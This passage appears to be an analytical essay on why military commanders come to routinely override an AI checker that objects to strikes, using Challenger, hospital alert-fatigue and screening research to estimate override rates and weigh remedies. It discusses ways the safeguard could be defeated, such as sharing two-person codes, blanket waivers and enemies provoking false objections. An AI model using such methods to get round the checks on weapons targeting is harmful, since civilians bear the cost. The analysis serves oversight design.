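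These flags could be far more informative than a note about an entry's age, because few real barracks have a business listing that places a school there, while most may have old entries. However, Iran's student news agency, ISNA, described the school's complex as including a clinic, a car wash, a car repair shop and a furniture workshop. If other bases have similar neighbors, software that looks for signs of civilian life will find them around many valid targets.

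None of the reports on the changes gives figures for how often Maven raises flags or how often they are right. Examining the flags could be a lot of work. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. If Maven had flagged 5% of them, officers would have had 17 flags a day to examine, and at 20% they would have had 68. On an opening day with 1,000 targets, the same rates would produce 50 and 200 flags.

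Pentagon officials say that Maven does not remove targets and that human commanders decide on strikes, so a commander can still strike a flagged target. Maven also can't correct the official databases. If an officer investigates an inconsistency and finds the target valid, the faulty entry stays in the database, and the same flag may return the next time the target comes up. In New York, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert for a patient went on to override 99.9% of its repeats for that patient.

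## How overriding becomes routine, and what to expect of commanders

Nobody has published a study of commanders using a machine veto for months or years. The closest guide to the habits they might form is research on organizations that kept going despite repeated warnings, and much of it starts from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On January 28, 1986, hot gas leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and the crew died. Engineers at NASA and its contractor Thiokol had known for years that O-rings were coming back damaged.

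In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recounts that she began studying the Challenger case as an example of misconduct, in which managers broke rules to keep to the launch schedule. Thirteen months in, she examined three of the most controversial apparent violations and found that NASA's rules had permitted them. She concluded that managers and engineers had together come to accept more and more damage to the seals as normal, a process she named the normalization of deviance. In override normalization, a similar process, overriding a machine's objections starts as an exception that needs a reason and becomes the expected routine.

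### From one justified override to a standing waiver

Routine overriding can start with a good decision. Suppose a checker objects to a strike on a fuel depot because a business listing places a clinic at the address. The officer on duty spends 40 minutes on the file, finds that the clinic moved two years ago, and overrides the objection with a written reason. The strike goes ahead, and nobody reports civilian harm.

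NASA also treated O-ring damage carefully at first. Vaughan found that, launch after launch, inspectors discovered damage after the flight, and engineers analyzed it as a possible danger and then reclassified it as an "acceptable risk". The first acceptance set a numerical standard for erosion, which became a precedent when the next flight returned safely. The design specifications allowed no erosion, as Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* points out. But after the first decision, engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted.

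After the depot, the officer has a reason to spend less time on the next objection that rests on a business listing. If that strike brings no bad news either, the officer may only glance at the objection after it. At NASA, some warnings were mixed, because several undamaged flights would follow a repair. Others seemed weak, because the damage came from circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Eventually the warnings became routine. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that the share of flights with O-ring damage at one type of joint rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as technicians raised the pressure they used to test it.

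A hospital campus in Singapore has data on how attention declines from the very first alert. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) examines an alert, introduced in March 2017, that asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. They dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. Doctors took an average of 5.9 seconds over the first alert they saw and 2.4 seconds over the 60th, and interns and senior specialists were about equally quick to dismiss them. The researchers gave each doctor a habit score, H, which began at 0 and changed after every alert:

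new H = H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is the speed of learning. If α is 0.05, twenty dismissals in a row raise H from 0 to 0.64, and one considered response then lowers it only to 0.61. Doctors were more likely to dismiss an alert when their own H was higher. This is consistent with a habit in which each dismissal makes the next more likely, but a doctor who had correctly learned that the alert seldom mattered would also dismiss it more often and more quickly.

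One officer's shortcut becomes the unit's practice when others copy it. In *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, the medical ethicist John Banja (2010) describes how newcomers to a hospital see respected colleagues break a rule and hear them explain it as normal. A medical student watched a surgeon twice touch his instrument to his face mask and carry on operating. A nurse later told the student it was no big deal because they would load the patient with antibiotics. The patient recovered, so nothing happened to prove her wrong. An interviewee in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* tells of a clinician who at first thought his new hospital's process for obtaining blood was oddly loose, but accepted it after a while.

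Most of the people Banja describes believe they are doing their jobs well. Nurses in a neonatal unit were supposed to fetch a colleague to witness the disposal of leftover drugs and enter a password. They were busy and resented the suggestion that they might steal, so they shared their passwords. Arkin's governor requires codes from two people before a vetoed shot can go ahead. An operator and a superior who trusted each other could defeat that safeguard by sharing their codes.

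Someone may eventually make an override permanent instead of deciding each time. Banja was an expert witness in a case where an anesthesiologist switched off a patient's ventilator for an X-ray, it stayed off, and the patient never recovered. Someone had set the operating room's alarms to "suspend indefinite", possibly because the staff found the beeping irritating.

Overriding was more formal at NASA. In June 1985, inspectors found that the main O-ring in one joint had never sealed during a flight that April. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, although the engineers' model gave a maximum of 0.090, and the backup ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a "launch constraint". Under NASA's guidance, a constraint stayed in place until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy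 waived this one for every later flight. The Presidential Commission counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger and quoted a handwritten note on the problem report that the "constraint can be lifted by project manager".

Vaughan points out that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that followed an extra review, so each one was evidence that people were obeying the rules. The commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore". She is persuasive about the managers' intentions. However, NASA also required its centers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the O-ring constraint never reached that level. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-rings, but the commission found no mention of them in several inches of readiness papers for Challenger's last flight.

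A commander could issue the equivalent of a standing waiver by telling the staff to disregard business listings for all fuel depots. Every signed override on file would support the order, and most of the objections it suppressed would be false. But it would also suppress a correct objection to striking a depot whose clinic was still open.

Sometimes an organization accepts a risk before experiencing it. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam hit its wing. Vaughan reports that NASA had expected from the design stage to replace damaged heat tiles, so when foam debris damaged some on the first shuttle flight, staff classed the damage as maintenance. Engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings, but Vaughan found none about the foam. A checker's designers could likewise make a type of objection routine to override by labelling it "advisory" from the start.

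This kind of change happens in armed forces too. In 1994, US fighters over Iraq mistakenly shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, who analyzed the causes, coined the term "practical drift" for the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures", according to ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*.

### Drift or learning

There is less evidence for the normalization of deviance than its fame suggests. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found 33 academic papers that applied the idea to high-risk industries. Of these, 21 used secondary data such as accident reports, and seven more were case studies. Sedlar and colleagues also proposed a model of the process, which they describe as preliminary and untested.

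Case studies have a weakness here, because researchers usually pick organizations that have had a disaster and rarely write books about those that relaxed a rule without harm. Vaughan warns against judging past decisions by their known results, since NASA staff were dealing with anomalies on many parts of the shuttle on every mission.

The term also covers both following rules, as Vaughan's engineers did, and breaking them, as Banja's nurses did. An officer who reviews an objection and then overrides it, in a system that permits this, is in the engineers' position. An officer who ticks off a list of violations without reading them is closer to the nurses who shared passwords. Training or discipline might correct the second officer, but the first is already doing what the procedure requires.

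Lowering a standard after experience can also be right, because some standards are too cautious. An officer who stops spending 40 minutes on each objection may have correctly learned that eleven of every twelve are false. Whether the lower standard is justified depends on how good the officer's evidence is. NASA at least knew, when a shuttle came back, that the seals had held on that flight. An officer who receives no report of civilian harm after a strike knows much less, because harm may go unreported even when the strike has hit a clinic.

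### Twenty false alarms in a row

At the low base rate of 0.5%, about 8.3% of the checker's objections are right, so the chance that an officer's first 20 objections are all false is 0.917^20, or about 18%. If only 2% of objections are right, as they would be at a base rate of about 0.1%, that chance rises to about two in three. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct objection, an officer would have to see 35 objections in the first case and about 150 in the second.

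Twenty false alarms in a row are a fair reason to doubt a checker, because a program that objects at random is about five times as likely as this checker to produce such a run. But that comparison assumes the officer learns whether each objection was correct.

In practice, many wrong overrides would never enter the official record. If only one in 16 were discovered, the officer would recognize about 0.5% of all objections as correct, and there would be a 90% chance that the first 20 all seemed false. With a program that objected at random, that chance would be above 99%. The officer could therefore hardly tell a good checker from a useless one by experience.

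An officer who remembers twenty objections and no bad news will probably conclude that the checker doesn't work, even though that experience supports almost no conclusion.

### A campaign day with 1,000 strikes

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If a checker had examined 1,000 strikes of which five were bad, it would have objected, on average, to 4.5 of the bad ones and about 50 of the 995 sound ones. Only four or five of its roughly 54 objections would have been right.

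Reviewing all 54 objections at 20 minutes each would take 18 hours of staff time. Twenty minutes is a guess, but even an hour each would be little staff time for an operation of this size. Timing is the harder problem. If the objections were spread evenly over 24 hours, one would come every 27 minutes, and one officer on duty could just about keep up. If half of them came in the first three hours, three officers would have to work without a break, or strikes would have to wait. At the 2.4 seconds that doctors in Singapore eventually spent on an alert, one officer could clear all 54 in just over two minutes.

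The table compares that day with one when 5% of strikes are bad, a plausible rate for the start of a war fought from old target lists. The miss rates for officers who study every objection come from Wolfe's volunteers, 16% for the first day and 7% for the second.

| | 0.5% of strikes bad | 5% of strikes bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad strikes among the 1,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Objections | 54 | about 93 |
| Objections that are right | 4 or 5 | 45 |
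| Staff time at 20 minutes each | 18 hours | 31 hours |
| Bad strikes stopped if officers study every objection | about 4 | 42 |
| Bad strikes stopped if officers override a random 90% | about 1 every two days | 4 or 5 |

On the day with five bad strikes, officers who studied every objection would override around 90% of them, but they would stop about eight times as many bad strikes as officers who overrode the same share at random.

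The right-hand column is more worrying. Overriding nine objections in ten may be reasonable in the quiet months before a war, when nearly all objections are false. If officers keep doing so out of habit on a first day of war when half the objections are correct, about 40 bad strikes that the checker flagged will go ahead.

In practice, overriding is probably neither random nor consistently well-judged. In Karen Nanji's hospital study, reviewers judged 40% of the overrides inappropriate, according to Healthcare Dive. Doctors were mostly right to override warnings about duplicate drugs and mostly wrong to override those about kidney function, so they were using some judgment but not enough.

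### Commanders, clinicians and plant operators

Hospitals and industrial plants are imperfect guides to how commanders will behave in war. Several differences make commanders more likely to override a veto, and the two that discourage overriding do so only if someone investigates.

| | Clinicians | Plant operators | Commanders | Effect on overriding by commanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | Fairly steady | Calm, with sudden upsets | Often heaviest on opening days | More |
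| News of a wrong override | Often within days | Often within minutes | Often never | More, and less selective |
| Who bears the harm | The patient | Operators, colleagues and neighbors | Mostly strangers | More |
| Legal exposure | Negligence claims | Regulators and courts | Military discipline and war crimes law | Less, if anyone investigates |
| Records | Software logs each override | Plants log alarms and can log silencing | Depends on the design | Less, if anyone reads them |
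| Deception | Very little | Very little | The enemy can provoke objections | More |

Time pressure affects which problems people attend to, as well as how long they spend on each. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas damaged O-rings had no serious economic consequences. A delayed strike is like a failed parachute because superiors notice it immediately, but they may never learn of the harm caused by a wrong override.

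The US military now gets less information about its mistaken strikes. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, summarizes reporting by The Intercept that the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon also stopped developing a database that would have helped track civilian harm, and the center's remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike. When Airwars tried to send casualty reports to the command responsible for strikes on boats, it learned that the command had no system for handling them. Poor feedback makes mistakes seem rare, so officers override more often. It also keeps them from learning which kinds of objection deserve attention, which is probably the greater loss.

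Sedlar and colleagues contrast health workers, who manage dangers that mostly threaten other people, with workers in oil, gas and nuclear power, whose mistakes can kill them and their colleagues. They suggest that this personal danger makes those industries more proactive about risk. Commanders are further removed from the people they put at risk than doctors, who at least meet their patients, but a needless objection from the machine may endanger soldiers the commander knows. Self-interest is still a weak safeguard, because the crew of the Deepwater Horizon silenced alarms that protected their own lives.

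If a commander strikes a school after a recorded objection, a prosecutor could use the record as evidence. That should make overriding less attractive, especially for junior officers. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for an algorithm's harms onto lower-level operators. A captain who expects to take the blame might heed an objection that a general would dismiss. Legal risk could also lead officers to ask a superior for a general waiver, so that they aren't named in individual overrides. But doctors risk lawsuits and still override most drug alerts, so legal risk alone may not keep commanders from overriding routinely.

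Records work only if their readers get enough detail and have the power to act. At NASA, engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts. Vaughan found that by the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages, covered in ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. A monthly count of overrides would also lose the detail.

An enemy who learned what a checker objects to could trigger objections on purpose, which patients don't try to do with drug alerts. It could put up red crosses, invent business listings or park launchers beside schools. These tricks would work better the more consistently commanders heeded objections. Even a few known cases would let officers dismiss any inconvenient objection as a ruse. Some ruses would also give commanders good reason to hesitate over real military targets, since a launcher beside an occupied school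 puts the pupils at risk whatever the enemy's motive.

These differences suggest that commanders would override at least as often as doctors do, and with poorer judgment about which objections to override. The case for a higher rate is weaker than the case for poorer judgment, because doctors already override about 90% of many types of drug alert and a perfect judge would override 92% of this checker's objections. Objections to strikes would also be fewer and more serious than most drug alerts. The gene-specific painkiller alerts had an override rate of only 37%, so a checker that objected sparingly and specifically might be overridden much less often.

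### Predictions that strike logs could test

If this account is right, the logs of a command that uses a machine veto it can override should show several patterns:

- Commanders will override most often in the first days of a major campaign, even though old target lists may make bad strikes most common then. If habit matters more than haste, the override rate will instead climb as officers gain experience and stay high after the pace slackens.
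- The time officers spend on each objection will fall before the override rate changes much. In Singapore it fell by more than half over the first 60 alerts.
- Commanders will issue blanket waivers for whole classes of target, usually after a run of overrides in that class. They will renew these waivers more often than they let them lapse.
- Officers new to a unit will override less than their colleagues at first and match them within weeks or months.
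- The busiest units will override strong and weak objections at nearly the same rate, as prescribers in Alabama did with allergy alerts.
- After a widely known strike in which someone overrode a correct objection, overriding will drop sharply and then gradually return. NASA changed its procedures after Challenger and still came to accept the foam damage that destroyed Columbia.

The prediction about the opening days seems the safest. Minab fits it, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings to move faster, but the case also helped suggest the prediction, so it can't be used to test it. The prediction that overriding will return after a scandal is the least certain, because it rests on one agency's history.

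The whole account would be much less plausible if a command fought a large, fast campaign at a low base rate, overrode only half of its checker's objections, and stopped most of the bad strikes. Few outsiders could check this, because militaries rarely release logs of objections and overrides.

### When commanders defer too much

Many critics of military AI expect people to trust machines too much. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a research institute in London, fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality", as the Arms Control Association reports. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a congressional hearing in September 2026 at which witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to keep control. Green examined 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the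 vast majority of research suggests people can't do so reliably. One common failing is relying too much on the algorithm's advice.

These warnings mostly concern machines that recommend an action, such as targeting systems, where deference leads to more strikes. Officers who defer to a veto call off sound strikes instead. On the day with 1,000 strikes, a commander who heeded every objection would call off about 50 sound ones. Over the 13,000 targets of the Iran war's first 38 days, the total would be roughly 650, and some of the targets spared would have been missile launchers that later fired.

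Officers have personal reasons to defer to the machine's objections. A cancelled strike rarely leads to an inquiry, but bombing a school despite a recorded objection might end a career. Deference can also persist for the same reason that overriding does. When a commander cancels a strike, nobody learns that the building was a barracks after all unless someone investigates. An officer who heeded every objection might never discover that eleven in twelve were wrong.

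Too much deference may still be the less harmful error. On the day with five bad strikes, heeding every objection would let through about 0.5 of them, compared with about 1.2 if officers studied every objection and missed 16% of the bad strikes the machine flagged. But it would also cancel about 48 more sound strikes. Leaving staff time aside, heeding every objection does less harm than careful review only if letting through a bad strike is more than about 67 times as bad as cancelling a sound one. This assumes the enemy's behavior stays fixed, but an enemy who saw commanders heeding every objection would soon provoke more of them.

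Whether commanders defer too much or override too much probably depends on the operation. A command that carries out a few strikes a month, with lawyers and politicians watching closely, loses little by cancelling one. A command that has to hit hundreds of targets a day is under pressure to override. The same armed force could therefore defer too much in a small counterterrorism campaign and override too much in a large war. Review times would help expose both errors, because an officer who decides within three seconds has given the objection little thought, whether the decision is to cancel the strike or go ahead.

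## Ways to keep objections credible

When eleven of every twelve objections are wrong, a commander has good reason to doubt the next one, and training does not change that ratio. Better remedies increase the share of objections that are right or ensure that someone examines each one. Hospitals, airports and laboratories have tried most of these remedies. Nearly all either let more bad strikes through or take more staff time.

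### Objecting only in clear cases

A narrow checker would object only to strikes on clearly protected places, such as marked hospitals and publicly listed schools. MinAI, with its short list of protected things, comes close to this. Suppose 15 of the 50 bad strikes in 10,000 would hit such places, and the checker catches 90% of those 15 while objecting to only one sound strike in 1,000. It would raise about 24 objections, of which about 57% would be right, compared with 8% for the broad checker. But it would miss the other 35 bad strikes. It would not have stopped the attack on Basim Razzo's house in Mosul, for example, because ordinary homes are not on any protected list.

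If a missed bad strike counts as 100 units of harm and a needless objection as 1, the narrow checker leaves about 3,700 units of harm when commanders heed every objection, and the broad one leaves about 1,000. The broad checker loses this advantage once commanders override more than about two thirds of its objections at random. Doctors override around 90% of many kinds of drug alert, so the narrow checker could easily do better in practice.

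Nine Dutch intensive care units tried a similar restriction in 2018 and 2019. They switched, in random order, to software that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, patients received those combinations 12% less often (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). However, four of the units had not used drug interaction alerts before, so some of the improvement may come from introducing alerts rather than restricting them.

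*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) is less encouraging. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview, a Baltimore hospital, stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity but kept those for severe ones. The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but alert acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. For interaction alerts that appeared alone, it rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

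Even that small rise doesn't show that prescribers were paying more attention. If they had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and about 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise. The number of these alerts they accepted fell from 398 in the five months before the change to 175 in the five months after. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts dropped from 21.4% to 17.9%. A command that removes its weakest objections should therefore not expect officers to take the remaining ones more seriously straight away.

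Narrowing what a checker examines also makes the lack of an objection weaker evidence that a strike is safe. Commanders may still assume the strike is safe, much as some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. A narrow checker should therefore list what it did not examine.

### A second check on flagged strikes

A command can keep the broad checker and give flagged strikes a second, slower check, perhaps with a new drone pass or a recent satellite image. This would be too much work for all 10,000 strikes, but only the 543 flagged strikes need it.

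Suppose the second check also has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that its errors are independent of the first check's. After the first objection, the odds that a strike is bad are 18 to 199. A second objection multiplies them by 18 again, to 324 to 199, or a 62% chance. Of the strikes flagged by the first check, the second also flags about 40 of the 45 bad ones and 25 of the 498 sound ones.

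The gain shrinks quickly if the checks make the same mistakes. In the table below, the second check repeats the first one's result in some share of cases, because both depend on the same map or database, and is independent of the first in the rest.

| Share of verdicts repeated | Bad strikes still flagged | False alarms left | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | 62% |
| 10% | 41 | 72 | 36% |
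| 50% | 43 | 261 | 14% |
| All | 45 | 498 | 8% |

Where the second check gets its evidence therefore matters more than how sophisticated the check is. At Minab, for example, another review of the same file would probably have added little.

Adding a good second check modestly increases the number of missed strikes. If the two checks' errors are independent, and commanders heed every objection with or without the second check, misses and false alarms together cause about 975 units of harm, almost the same as the 1,000 from the first check alone. Commanders are much more likely to heed every objection when 62% of them are right.

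*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used records from 2024 to study a two-stage system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. When the software raises a warning, the doctor has to revise the prescription or give a reason for keeping it. If a pharmacist is online, they review the reason. Pharmacists ruled on 1,089 of these cases and approved the prescription in 868 (80%). Of the prescriptions they approved, 97% went ahead, compared with 37% of those they disapproved. Doctors thus paid attention to an objection that a person had confirmed, even though they could still reject it.

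The hospital's system also lets a prescription go ahead if the pharmacist does not respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists ran out of time in about a fifth of the cases sent to them. A strike checker should avoid this rule, because the second check would disappear whenever its reviewers were overloaded, as they probably would be on the first day of a war.

### Objections graded by likelihood or severity

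A checker could also show how strong each objection is. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this idea in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* with 44 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. While doing sums to order chemicals, the students had a few seconds to decide whether to repair each container of finished product that passed a control station. They could not check the alerts for themselves. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. The alarm systems differed in how many alert levels they had, but each raised 68 alerts per 100 containers.

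| System | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, as students did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that students had simplified the three-level system by treating yellow as "all clear" and acting on most of the rest. If so, a single alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well.

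*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested that possibility and found that the strict single alarm led to the fewest misses overall. The alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems did, but people acted on every alarm it gave, which more than made up for the difference.

This result favors strict thresholds, but in these experiments a miss was no worse for the students than a needless repair, and faults were common. Strict thresholds could be harmful when checking strikes. Suppose the strike checker raises a red objection above the strict threshold at which half its objections are right, and an amber one between that threshold and the original. At the low base rate it would raise 56 red objections, 28 of them right, and 487 amber ones, 17 of them (3.5%) right. Officers would probably ignore the amber objections, as the students ignored yellow alerts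 that were right 18% of the time. Yet heeding all the amber objections would prevent 1,700 units of harm and cause 470. One solution is to show commanders only the red objections at first and send the amber ones to the second check.

Hospitals more often grade alerts by severity, meaning how bad the outcome could be. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals with the same interaction-checking service, only one of which displayed alerts differently by severity. Prescribers at that hospital accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other. But the hospital that graded its alerts used hard stops for the most severe ones, so we can't infer from the 100% whether doctors believed them. The acceptance rates for moderately severe alerts, 29% with grading and 10% without, are better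 evidence, although the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

Severity labels alone may do little to make people heed alerts. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of outpatient prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones. The Shanghai hospital's three alert levels stopped 1%, 54% and 97% of flagged prescriptions, but the levels also required different things of the doctor, from nothing at the lowest to revising the prescription at the highest. This probably explains most of the difference.

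*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that experts disagree on how many severity levels to use for drug interactions. One panelist argued that an interaction should be rated more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk. By the same reasoning, an objection to bombing a warehouse would get a higher grade if the warehouse will still be there tomorrow, because the strike can wait.

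An objection to a strike needs to reflect both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A 3% chance of hitting a full school may deserve a stronger objection than a 30% chance of hitting an empty shed.

### Removing objections known to be false

Software could suppress objections that keep coming back after someone has shown they are wrong. Masud and colleagues, for example, thought the Alabama hospital could drop 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

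The narrower filter is much safer. It would remove only the 52% of alerts in which the patient had received the drug after someone recorded the allergy, which is fairly good evidence of tolerance. The broader filter would also remove the 18% in which the patient had received the drug only before then, and in some of these cases that dose may have caused the reaction. Prescribers accepted just 1,074 alerts all year, and the broader filter would have removed 718 of them, about two thirds.

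If a strike checker could drop 52% of its false alarms and keep every correct objection, its predictive value would rise from 8% to 16%. Dropping 70% would raise it to 23%. Filtering is worth doing, but most objections would still be wrong.

The filter also needs good evidence before it suppresses an objection, such as a dated photograph showing that a clinic has closed. An earlier strike on the site with no reported harm is poor evidence, because the harm may have gone unreported. Buildings change use, so a suppression should expire after a set time, as the alarm standards for industrial plants suggest for shelved alarms.

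Correcting the underlying database would be better still, but corrections don't always last. Légat and colleagues cite a study of patients whose records listed a penicillin allergy although a skin test had been negative. Of the 55 who returned to the medical center within a year, 20 had the allergy recorded again without a proper reason. Importing an old list could likewise put a closed clinic back in a targeting database, so the correction should include the photograph and its date.

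### Hard stops and the Philadelphia trial

A hard stop blocks an action even if the user doubts the warning behind it. Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that was close to a hard stop in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can cause dangerous bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter.

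About half of the 1,981 clinicians received the new alert. When they ordered one drug for a patient on the other, the system displayed a message that it could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get around this by stating that the drug was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist. For the other half, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber.

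Clinicians who saw the new alert dropped the order for at least ten minutes in 57% of 194 cases, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group. The comparison may slightly understate the effect of the pharmacists' calls, since some could have come after the ten minutes.

The university's ethics board at first objected to the trial because the alert seemed so obviously useful that withholding it from the control group would be wrong. It then required monitoring for harm, which found that the new alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but the trial ended early, after six months.

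If the clinicians with the new alert had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. That is one known delay for every 21 extra orders the alert stopped. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those 21 patients would have bled, which the trial did not establish.

A wrongly blocked strike could do harm within minutes if troops under fire need it. Designers could add a standard exception for such requests, like the pneumonia exception in Philadelphia. But an exception for troops under fire would also have covered the 2015 attack on the hospital in Afghanistan, which is the best argument for a hard stop. Officers in a hurry would also learn to give that reason for other requests.

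It would be safer to reserve hard stops for objections that are nearly always right, such as an objection to striking a confirmed entry on the No Strike List, and to rehearse the procedure for lifting one until it takes only minutes. Officers may also accept hard stops more readily if they are rare. TechTarget quotes a review of hard stops in hospitals that found two studies in which users accepted them well, and one of those studies attributed this to how seldom the stops appeared. Officers who rarely see false hard stops also have less reason to disable them, as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon did with their automatic shutdown.

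### A limit on objections per officer

Industrial plants limit the number of alarms that one operator receives, and a command could limit objections in the same way. If each objection takes 20 minutes to examine, an officer can handle 24 in an eight-hour shift. Any more will get a superficial look or none.

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to raise the threshold until few enough objections remain. On a day with 1,000 strikes of which 5% are bad, the original threshold produces about 93 objections, 45 of them right, and the strict one produces about 31, 28 of them right. The officer's workload falls by two thirds and the objections become highly credible, but 17 bad strikes that the original threshold would have caught go ahead without an objection.

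A limit avoids this loss if it leads to more officers or a slower pace of strikes. Strikes that drew objections would wait in a queue, strongest objections first, while the rest went ahead. Commanders would dislike the delay, and some targets would move before anyone reviewed their files.

The case for a limit depends on the time officers need, because there is only weak evidence that alerts are more persuasive when there are fewer of them. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* cites two earlier studies in which hospitals reduced their alerts and acceptance stayed the same, and two more that found no link between the number of alerts and acceptance.

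### Seeded test cases

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so many airports project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. Managers use the results to find screeners who need more training. A command could likewise add files with planted errors to the queue of objections that officers review, such as a file that labels a school as a barracks.

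Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding cases known to contain a target helps people find rare targets. Students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the experimenters mixed in 50 displays that always had a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. The benefit seems to have come from making targets appear more common, not just from the feedback after each test.

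But the benefit did not extend to other targets. When students looked for both T and O, and every test display contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Officers who practiced on mislabelled schools might therefore remain poor at noticing that a family had moved into a former headquarters.

Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Jeremy Wolfe's group to reduce misses of rare targets, of which only bursts of frequent targets worked, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening every image twice. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that fake threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could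 make them less useful. An error planted in a target file would have to resemble a real one, and real errors often have no visible signs.

Seeding also takes time. Adding 80 test cases to the 543 objections would raise the share with a real or planted error from 8% to 20%, but officers would have 15% more files to review. Raising the share to half would take about 450 test cases and nearly double the work. Officers should know that the tests exist, and a test file must have no connection to a weapon. An officer may mistake a real objection for a test, or frequent tests may lead officers to overestimate how common bad strikes are and cancel too many sound ones.

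A message after each override saying "false alarm confirmed" could also make officers less willing to heed the next objection, even if every message were true. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, though not reliably worse at telling targets from other objects. The reluctance was greater in studies that gave feedback after every case, presumably because people kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. The largest effects came from small studies, which may be a sign of publication bias.

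Test cases also let a command check whether overriding an objection was right, because the correct answer is known. It can seldom check this for real strikes, so this use may be more valuable than the practice that test cases provide.

### Auditing overrides

An override rate alone isn't enough to tell careful officers from careless ones. The table compares two groups of officers. The first studies all 543 objections but misses 16% of the bad strikes among them, and the second overrides 90% of the objections at random.

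| | Careful officers | Random overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Objections overridden | 505 (93%) | 489 (90%) |
| Overrides that were wrong | 7 (1.4%) | about 40 (8%) |
| Chance that a sample of 50 overrides includes a wrong one | about 50% | about 99% |

An audit of 50 overrides could therefore tell the two groups apart reasonably well. The auditors would need evidence that the officers did not have, such as later imagery or interviews with neighbors, because rereading the same file would repeat any error in it. They should also examine some objections that officers heeded, without being told which objections had been heeded, to see how many sound strikes the command cancelled.

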